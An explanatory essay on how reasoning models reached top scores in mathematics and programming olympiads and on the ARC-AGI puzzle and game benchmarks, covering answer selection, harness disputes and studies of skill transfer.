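OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning helped o1, the company's first reasoning model, correct its errors, divide problems into parts and try another approach when one failed. It also reports that scores rose with more computing in training and with more computing during the test. The paper describes the training only in outline and omits the exact algorithm, the problems and the amount of computing.

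Google explained its olympiad entry in somewhat more detail. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think explored several solutions at once and could combine them before answering. They write that Google also gave the model extra reinforcement learning with problem-solving and theorem-proving data, access to a curated collection of good solutions, and general hints about olympiad problems in its instructions. They do not say how many solutions the model explored or how Google determined whether a practice proof was right.

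OpenAI disclosed less. In an announcement that appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), its researcher Alexander Wei called the system an experimental reasoning model and said that it worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. OpenAI said the model was not specific to the olympiad.

The missing detail about practice proofs matters because software can compare two numbers but cannot reliably mark an argument in prose. One published solution is to train a language model as the marker. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, describes a system that includes such a marker, revises its own drafts and uses extra computing during the test. MiniMax reports scores above the gold threshold on the 2025 problems. Language models that check proofs are much less dependable than Lean or the rules of chess. They still miss many errors and report some that do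 not exist, as Castelvecchi (2026) found in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*.

### Many attempts and one answer

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. If it makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98% (1 − 0.98^200), and on average four succeed. But if it can submit only one answer, it has to identify a successful attempt, and choosing at random brings the chance back to 2%.

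Lean would find a correct formal proof among the 200 every time. A less reliable checker helps much less. If it accepts 95% of the right attempts and 5% of the wrong ones, it will accept about four right attempts and ten wrong ones, so an attempt picked at random from those it accepts will be right about 28% of the time.

Attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose the model solves half of the problems in 4% of attempts and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 200 attempts at each problem would solve only half of them, and another thousand would not solve the rest.

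OpenAI's paper on competitive programming shows how much it can matter which answers a system submits. The paper covers the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming counterpart of the mathematics olympiad. The contest had six problems worth a total of 600 points, divided into subtasks with their own points, and each entrant could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming and a selection procedure that its engineers designed for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote software that generated 256 random test inputs, and the procedure grouped programs that gave identical outputs on them, because correct programs usually agree while incorrect ones fail in different ways. The procedure then ranked the groups using a learned score and test results, and submitted programs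 from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

The system scored 213 points, in the middle of the human field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection procedure, the score rose to 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had written enough correct programs for a gold medal, but the selection procedure had failed to pick them out.

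OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer model, o3, without the elaborate procedure. The model wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. They scored 395.64, above the gold threshold, within the normal submission limit. o3 had learned during training to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slower but simple and easy to get right, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

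OpenAI also simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that gives programmers ratings much as chess federations rate players.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, submitting only programs that pass the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
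| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

o3's lead over o1-ioi does not by itself show that a general method beats a hand-designed strategy, because o3 also had more reinforcement learning and, for the IOI test, newer training data. The strategy did help o1-ioi, raising its rating by about 400 points. OpenAI ran the o3 test after the contest, though it reports that the problems were newer than the training data and that a search found no copies in it. Even so, o3 reached the gold standard without components made for the contest, whereas Deep Blue could not have played a game without its chess chips and chess knowledge.

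Hand-designed selection remained useful for other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their software generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn.

### Why this is not brute force

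A system that writes 10,000 programs cannot be using the method of Deep Blue, which examined 36 billion positions in three minutes, because there are too many possible texts to search. If a proof is 1,000 tokens long and each token is one of 50,000, there are 50,000 to the power 1,000 possible texts, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, and almost none of them are grammatical. At Deep Blue's rate of 200 million a second, a machine running since the Big Bang would have checked about 10²⁶ of them.

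A model that succeeds once in fifty attempts can therefore already do nearly all of what a proof requires before any selection begins. If every token carries the same small risk of ruining the proof, and the model never recovers from a mistake, a 2% success rate over 1,000 tokens corresponds to a risk of about 0.4% per token. Halving that risk would raise the success rate to about 14%, roughly what the original model would achieve with seven or eight attempts and a perfect checker. Real models can notice a mistake and go back, so the true relation is looser, but small improvements in what the network proposes can still replace a lot of sampling.

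AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining a thousandth as many positions a second. The programming models also came to search less, with o3 needing about 1,000 programs per problem where o1-ioi had written 10,000 for each subtask.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

The olympiad scores rest on different kinds of authority.

| Olympiad | System | Score out of 42 | Who vouches for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
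| 2024 | AlphaProof with a geometry program | 28 | Two mathematicians, applying the olympiad's rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 35 | Olympiad coordinators |
| 2025 | Experimental reasoning model (OpenAI) | 35 | OpenAI |
| 2026 | dots-note-3.0 (Xiaohongshu) | 42 | Olympiad organizers, according to the company |
| 2026 | Celia (Huawei) | 42 | Huawei |

In 2025 the organizers confirmed that Google's proofs were complete and correct, but Luong and Lockhart add that this review did not cover the model or the process that produced them.

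Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released contests, reports scores below 40% for these models on the 2025 olympiad, while the two gold-level systems earned 83% of the points. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* interprets Google's result as realizing potential that existing models already had. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best public model in MathArena's early tests, had solved one problem of moderate difficulty when allowed to keep the best of four attempts. On Epoch's reading, extra training and computing made existing ability more reliable, which is consistent with the way repeated attempts raise the chance of success. This reading does not explain which part of the training made the difference, and Google and OpenAI have not published enough to determine this.

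In July 2026, Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, and Huawei both announced perfect scores. Xiaohongshu said that the organizers had graded its model's solutions and that the rules forbade human intervention, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had a time limit. Seven of the 666 students also scored a perfect 42, so the two systems tied with the top students.

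The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that the ban on intervention covered choosing among several solutions, so any selection had to happen inside the system. The companies had not published the size of their models, the computing they used or the number of attempts. Deedy Das, an American investor, said that he gave the problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored 42. His test was informal, and proofs in prose are easy to mark too generously.

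Scores in programming contests are less open to doubt because a computer marks the entries. At the 2025 World Finals of the ICPC, the university contest, OpenAI's entry solved all twelve problems, which would have been enough to win. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think performed at gold-medal level. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports these results and that an OpenAI system ranked behind only five of 330 human participants at the IOI in the same year.

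In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for leading competitive programmers. In the heuristic division, entrants try to get the highest score on an open-ended task. The algorithm division requires exact and efficient solutions. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm division a year earlier. This time the system solved all five problems, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. The event was an exhibition match sponsored by OpenAI.

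The system took hours to solve two of the AtCoder problems, solving one after about three hours of failed attempts and the other even later. The programmer known as Psyho, who beat OpenAI's entry in the heuristic division in 2025, observed that such systems used to find a solution quickly or not at all. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 inside a small harness (the software around a model during a test) that let it use more computation.

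Other developers still train models specifically for such contests. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a system whose developers assembled a large collection of problems, used reinforcement learning with rewards from running the programs, and had the models refine their solutions repeatedly during the test. They tried the system on the IOI problems of 2025 and 2026.

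These reports do not show that one unchanged model entered several contests. OpenAI has said repeatedly that it did not train its systems for particular competitions, but its ICPC entry was an ensemble of several general reasoning models, and its olympiad entry was an experimental model that outsiders could not examine. Google's Deep Think competed in both mathematics and programming, but the olympiad version had the extra training and hints. The best evidence of breadth in a single model is that GPT-5, which the public used for all sorts of work, solved eleven of the ICPC problems. OpenAI's and Google's results therefore show that one family of models can reach the top in two subjects, which no chess program did.

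### How far the likeness to chess goes

Like chess programs, AlphaProof and the reasoning models depend on automatic checking. It lets a system practise on its own attempts without a human teacher and use extra computing during the test to get better results. A sceptic can fairly infer that success in contests predicts little about tasks whose answers are hard to check. The 2025 olympiad weakens this inference a little, because the proofs were in prose and human experts marked them. How much depends on training details that Google and OpenAI have not described.

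Self-generated practice also works differently outside games. AlphaZero could start with random settings because even a chess game of random legal moves ends in a result. Random text almost never proves a theorem, so a system that started that way would hardly ever earn a reward. Kripner and Straka had to train their network on mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs before its own practice could start, and AlphaProof and the reasoning models also began with language models. These systems depend much more on human writing than AlphaZero did on human chess.

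Reasoning models also have no fixed set of moves and don't need a tree of positions. A model can try one approach, drop it and start another in the same stretch of text, and nobody has to write a new evaluation function when the subject changes from geometry to programming. Castelvecchi reports that many recent advances in mathematics came from general-purpose language models without special mathematical training.

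Learning alone does not explain the breadth of language models, though. AlphaZero learned both to propose moves and to evaluate positions, but the network that played chess could not play Go because it could only take in chess positions and output chess moves. A language model can take in any problem that someone can put into words, though it may not answer well. Reinforcement learning on contest problems could improve its work in many subjects or mainly in those that resemble the contests, and the training method alone does not show which.

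## Can a program built for the test pass it?

When a special-purpose program like Deep Blue passes a test, passing becomes weaker evidence of general intelligence, but this does not show how any other system passed. A pocket calculator can multiply without any wider ability, yet nobody concludes that a child who multiplies well has no wider ability.

Olympiad geometry is a lot like chess in that a program built for the test can pass it. This is much less true of the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet designed to prevent a repeat of Deep Blue.

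### Olympiad geometry

In the 1970s the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün developed a method for proving geometry theorems with algebra. A simple example is the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle. Let the circle have its centre at (0, 0) and a radius of 1, with a diameter from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). A third point (x, y) lies on the circle if x² + y² − 1 = 0. The lines from that point to the two ends of the diameter are perpendicular if (x + 1)(x − 1) + y² = 0. Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, which proves the theorem. For much harder figures with many more equations, Wu's method likewise checks whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the equations for the assumptions, leaving aside degenerate cases such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line.

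DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from January 2024, works more like a student. *AlphaGeometry2*, an essay by Marcus and Ernest Davis, explains the design. A deduction engine, a kind of program researchers have built since the late 1950s, uses the rules of school geometry to derive new facts from the given ones. It often gets stuck until it is given an extra line, circle or point that the problem does not mention. A language model proposes these additions. DeepMind trained the model on a huge set of automatically generated proofs instead of text from the web.

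AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the average for a gold medallist. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues ran Wu's method on the same problems, and it solved 15 by itself. Combined with a deduction engine that had no neural network, it solved 21 on a laptop, with a limit of five minutes per problem. In 2025 HAGeo, which also has no neural network, solved 28. It uses rules of thumb that its programmers wrote to choose which points to add to the diagram.

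| Program | Neural network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Wu's method | No | 15 of 30 |
| Wu's method with a deduction engine | No | 21 of 30 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 of 30 |
| AlphaGeometry with Wu's method | Yes | 27 of 30 |
| HAGeo | No | 28 of 30 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Yes | 42 of 50 |

The 30 problems come from past olympiads, so anyone designing rules of thumb could look at them first. Still, these results make it hard to argue that solving olympiad geometry problems requires anything like general intelligence.

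AlphaGeometry2, the version that took part in the 2024 olympiad, solved 84% of the 50 olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the average gold medallist solves 81.8%. People first had to translate the problems into the program's notation. When DeepMind tried to automate the translation, it worked for 30 of the 50, so a system that started from the English text could have solved at most 60%. Six of the 50 used ideas that the notation cannot express, such as three-dimensional figures. Marcus and Davis add that the notation leaves out many basic ideas that olympiad problems never use, so a good student can easily solve problems that cannot be written in it.

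None of these programs can attempt the rest of an olympiad paper, which has six problems and usually only one or two in geometry. The closest thing to a special-purpose entry for a whole paper was DeepMind's pair of systems in 2024, which solved four problems. One of the systems, AlphaProof, began as a language model. No hand-built program is known to come close to solving a full paper, and it is hard to see how one would, because combinatorics problems have no common form that a single procedure could exploit.

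The geometry programs are therefore only slightly relevant to the reasoning models of 2025. Those models wrote proofs for five of the six problems, including geometry, and worked from the ordinary text. A language model may also set up coordinates and calculate, as some students do, but unlike Wu's method, it first has to read the problem and choose that approach.

### Puzzles designed to block the shortcut

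The hidden puzzles in ARC-AGI each follow a different rule, so programmers cannot supply the answers in advance, but they can supply the parts that rules are made of. Suppose a programmer writes 100 operations on coloured grids, such as rotating, cropping, or filling an enclosed area. There are 100 million ways to apply four of them in a row. A computer can search through them all, check each sequence against the examples, and keep any that turns the input grid into the output grid every time. It can then apply that sequence to the new grid.

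The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved 20% of the hidden puzzles with this kind of brute force. Other teams solved different puzzles, and together the entries solved 49% of the set. Something like the chess method could thus solve nearly half of the first puzzle set. The winning program could do nothing else, yet it outscored language models that could write essays. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024.

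The second set, ARC-AGI-2, avoids puzzles that such a search can solve. People have since tried very small neural networks on both sets. One of them, CompressARC, has about 76,000 parameters, or adjustable numbers, while a large language model has hundreds of billions. It starts from random settings for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It looks for the shortest description of the grids, on the theory that a short description has to capture the rule. For example, "reflect each shape" is shorter than a list of every cell. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, puts CompressARC's score at about 20 to 34% on the first set and 4% on the second.

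The Tiny Recursive Model, whose paper won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, has 7 million parameters. It drafts an answer and then revises it many times. It trains only on ARC-style puzzles, along with rotated and recoloured copies of them. The paper reports scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The 2025 contest for programs drew 1,455 teams. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The grand prize required 85%, and nobody won it. The winning entry, NVARC, came from two researchers at NVIDIA, who further trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on the puzzles.

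| System | Built for the puzzles? | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 contest winner | Yes | 20% | – |
| CompressARC | Yes | 20–34% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Yes | 45% | 8% |
| NVARC | A language model with extra training | – | 24% |
| o3 (December 2024) | No, but trained on the public puzzles | 75.7% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | No | – | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | No | 97.5% | 90.4% |

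The figures do not all come from the same puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle, while ARC Prize paid its human testers $5 per puzzle plus a fee for turning up. The scores for Claude Opus 5 come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

A special-purpose machine passed the test in chess, but on ARC-AGI-2, general-purpose models score far above any program made for the contest. Nobody has built a narrow program that scores 90%, so critics cannot cite one to discount a general-purpose model's score of 90%.

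Two things weaken this comparison. Contest entries must run on a small computing budget, and someone who spent as much as the AI companies do might build a much better puzzle solver. A general model can also be given special training. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles before it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for practice, and Chollet still considered the result a real advance in adapting to new tasks. But a company could also generate a million similar puzzles and train on them, and outsiders could not tell how much of the score came from practice.

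### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes this kind of preparation harder. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few numbered controls, one of which clicks on a chosen cell, but gets no instructions. The player might press a control, see a small square move, find that it stops at grey cells, and then notice that the level ends when the square reaches a cell of its own colour. Later levels of the same game add complications.

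Game designers made every game by hand, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reports that there are 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize keeps the rest private because AI companies could train on them if they leaked, its staff member Lukas Donkers told Push to Talk. The scores below come from the "semi-private" games, which the public cannot see, although a company's servers receive them whenever ARC Prize tests its model.

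The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions that takes. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason or run its own programs for as long as it likes without penalty. The Decoder reported that the rules at launch compared the model's action count on each level with that of the second-best of ten people new to the game, then squared the ratio. A model that took 40 actions where the person took 20 got a quarter of the credit. Pressing buttons at random therefore scores almost nothing, even when it eventually works.

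Soon after launch, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced that the standard on each level would be the median player instead of the second-best, because one lucky run could set a standard that few people met. This made the test somewhat easier.

The launch scores were all below 1%. The highest, after the change in scoring, was 0.50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same general conditions, and 99.9% with different software around it.

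Recordings of the games give some idea of what improved. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 attempts by two earlier models, which both scored under half a percent. These models often saw correctly what one action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. GPT-5.6 Sol usually understood the game but could not turn what it had learned into a long plan, according to ARC Prize findings in Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, which The Decoder says no model had done before. Astra went further, writing the rules of each game as logical statements and inventing a shorthand for tracking the position.

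The usual figure of 100% for humans means that people can solve every game, not that each person solves all of them efficiently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%, while Alberto wrote that people reliably score above 90%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate at least comes from ARC Prize's records of games people played.

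### The dispute over the harness

The two September scores differ because of the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both versions. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the record grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction).

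| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Although more reasoning usually costs more, it costs less here because a model that thinks longer about each action needs fewer actions to finish. With the Provider Adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". If the model wrote little or no hidden reasoning at that setting, most of the gain probably came from a fuller record of the game so far.

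OpenAI had complained about the test in July. Its engineers found that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

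Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as the tester reported them along with the cost. Astra's 99.9% is legitimate under that rule. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web reports that it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, since those features work with OpenAI's own models.

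The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, and there is no good reason for a test of general ability to erase a model's memory after each move. The Standard score is better for comparing companies. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's Standard score of 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. With memory preserved, the gain is from roughly 38% to nearly 100%, though the two figures come from different sets of games.

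Other developers have since shown how much an older model can gain from its software. NVIDIA reports that its AVO agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler set-up that let the same model read and write files and run programs. The model saved each position to a file, searched the record of its own moves, and wrote 734 short programs over 25 games. Strands sells nothing specific to puzzles, but the company is reporting on its own product, and the 25 games are the ones open to the public. Success on public games can be misleading. An early harness that researchers had designed around a few of them raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

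### Programs built for the games

In a trial contest before the official launch, special-purpose agents played three private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* reports the results from August 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%, and the runner-up scored 6.71%. StochasticGoose was a small network that learned during play which actions changed the screen. It could avoid useless clicks but had no real representation of a goal.

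In the current contest, by contrast, the three leading entries at the end of June 2026 were all built around a general language model, according to ARC Prize. The first-place entry, from a group called Tufa Labs, gives a model with 27 billion parameters a place to write and run Python programs, and lets it treat each game as a programming problem. The second- and third-place agents show pictures of the board to a slightly larger model and prompt it for the next actions.

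The details give little support for expecting a chess-style shortcut here. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made its agent worse, and that better general models and letting the model see images improved results. The third-placed entrant built an elaborate system for proposing and comparing actions, but got his best score with all of it switched off. Only the second entry had a notable hand-written rule, which made the agent prefer to click on small, button-like shapes in rare colours.

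ARC Prize's description gives no scores for these entries, and the final results are due on 4 December. So far no program without a general language model is known to come anywhere near passing ARC-AGI-3. In 2025 the narrow agents still faced little competition, so the change took about a year.

### The claim that Astra is AGI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a news conference on 3 September that people looking back in a couple of years would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to OpenAI's Astra model. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story*. The same article says that OpenAI itself never called Astra AGI. Brockman's remark, though hedged, comes close to doing so. OpenAI claimed more narrowly in its launch post that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning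 that the test can't measure further progress.

ARC Prize did not agree that this amounted to AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and a meaningful step towards generalization. But he recalled that ARC Prize had said at launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The foundation published this before any model scored even 1%, so nobody can fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts.

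Gary Marcus replied in a post called "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", whose points appear in the Physics Forums discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*. He found Astra impressive and felt vindicated that it built symbolic models of the games, since he had argued for years that AI would need them. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks, and the best performance in domains where a computer can check the answer. He complained that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system works. He called his whole assessment very tentative.

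Marcus mentioned a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might manage by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Another is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra's result is the closest yet to success at that task, though the ARC games are tiny compared with commercial ones. Marcus knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of the ten.

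### What the games can show

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra was not told the rules of the games or the goal, whereas the designers of Deep Blue and AlphaZero had supplied both. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and on average it needed about half as many as people. Chollet's objection that a high score might reflect only the engineers' knowledge is much weaker here.

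The objection that a program could be built for the test still has some force, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company prepared Astra. The hidden games are new, but they are recognizably similar to the 25 public ones. A company could generate thousands of small grid games and train a model to explore them. The resulting skill at learning grid games would be broader than skill at any one of them, but it might not extend to learning a trade or a language. The score alone doesn't show whether the rise from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months came from broad improvement or heavy practice on such games.

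The action count also leaves out most of the experience and effort behind a result. It does not include a human tester's lifetime of ordinary experience, Astra's training on more text than anyone could read, or anything a model calculates between actions. A model can write a program that imitates the game, try thousands of moves inside it, and then perform only the best sequence. Strands' agent wrote programs throughout its games. This resembles chess search, but people had described the game to Deep Blue, whereas this system first has to discover the game and write the description itself.

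Players can discover the rules of these games in unusually few actions because the games are deterministic, which means that the same action in the same position always has the same effect. If a control opens a door once, the player knows the rule. Suppose instead that a treatment works either 50% or 70% of the time, and both rates are equally likely at the start. One success raises the odds in favour of 70% only to 1.4 to 1. If the true rate is 70%, it takes about 36 trials on average to reach odds of 20 to 1. Learning a deterministic game in very few actions therefore doesn't show that a player can learn efficiently from probabilistic evidence.

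The games are also closed. Everything that matters is in a small grid, no other player reacts or deceives, and a level ends when the player wins. Someone who takes over a failing project, by contrast, has to find out which facts matter, deal with people who want different things, and decide what would count as finishing. ARC-AGI-3 does require a model to infer its goal, which chess never did, but the designers have set exactly one goal to find, and the game confirms when the player has reached it.

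## Does skill at one task carry over to others?

To find out whether practice at one task helps with others, researchers test a model on one kind of task before and after training it on another. If the model improves at the task it didn't practise, the improvement is called transfer.

Other studies compare finished models' scores across tests. Models that do well on one test usually do well on others, but this pattern can't show that one skill produced another, because a developer with a large budget may have trained its model for every test.

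### Training on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer directly in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same collection of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, which the researchers had filtered to keep only those with the right final answer. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right final answer.

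The researchers then gave the models twelve tests. Four were in mathematics, and four needed other kinds of reasoning: programming, graduate-level science, planning, and healthcare exam questions. The last four were tasks that needed little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions exactly.

| Average score (%) | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
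|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement-learning average for other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Training by imitation taught mathematics almost as well as reinforcement learning did, but it made performance on other tasks much worse. Imitation lowered the programming score from 29.7% to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 40.6% even though the training included no programming problems.

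Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less harm because it changes the model less. They asked both models to write a resignation email and counted the words or parts of words that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 in the reinforcement-learning model's email and 158 in the imitation model's response. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are useful when working through a hard problem but out of place in a resignation email.

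The averages exaggerate the transfer, though. About two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning model's gain on other reasoning comes from the planning test, where its score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. That test is multiple-choice, and 10.7% is probably worse than guessing, so the original model must often have failed to give its answer in a usable form. Without the planning test, the average gain drops from 21 points to just under 10 for the reinforcement-learning model, and from 15 points to less than 1 for the imitation model.

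The losses should be interpreted with the same caution. On a test of telling true content from invented content, the imitation model scored 2.3%, where random guessing should score about 50%. Forgetting facts would not lower the score that far below chance. The model was probably not answering in the expected format, which is a real fault but easier to fix than lost knowledge.

Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 models released by other developers. They divided each model's relative gain on other tests by its relative gain in mathematics. On tasks that need little reasoning, this ratio was negative for all nine imitation-trained models they list and positive for five of the six reinforcement-learning models. But all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, while seven of the nine imitation-trained models started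 from versions that had been, and so had more skill to lose. The experiment with identical copies is better evidence, although it covers only one model of modest size.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the extent of transfer from reinforcement learning as actively debated. The paper uses the same mathematics problems on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

### Training on games

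If practice at mathematics can help with programming, practice at games might help with mathematics. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a model on tic-tac-toe, a simple trading game, and Kuhn poker, which uses three cards and a single round of betting. The model played both sides, as AlphaZero did, and was rewarded only for the result of each game. The researchers then gave it six mathematics tests and two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

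| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Training on tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker, surprisingly raised reasoning scores by ten points. Kuhn poker alone produced most of that gain, taking the smallest Qwen model to 43.4%. But only base models made large gains. Llama, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4.

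This pattern suggests that the games mostly taught the base models to use mathematics they had already learned. The game results also support this. Before training, the base model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker than a player who moved at random, so it was very probably not using all the ability it had. It won 19% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across six different games. After self-play it won 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-trained model won 57.6%.

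Liu and colleagues propose a more ambitious explanation, that games teach habits of reasoning. They used GPT-4.1 to look for three such habits in the models' written working. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as one would expect if the model used them where they fitted. These counts are consistent with transfer, but they don't show that the habits produced the correct answers.

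The effect also depended heavily on the details of training. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse, and training against a fixed opponent helped less than self-play because the model learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. When the researchers left out an adjustment for the advantage of moving first or holding different information, the model stopped writing out its working and its reasoning scores fell.

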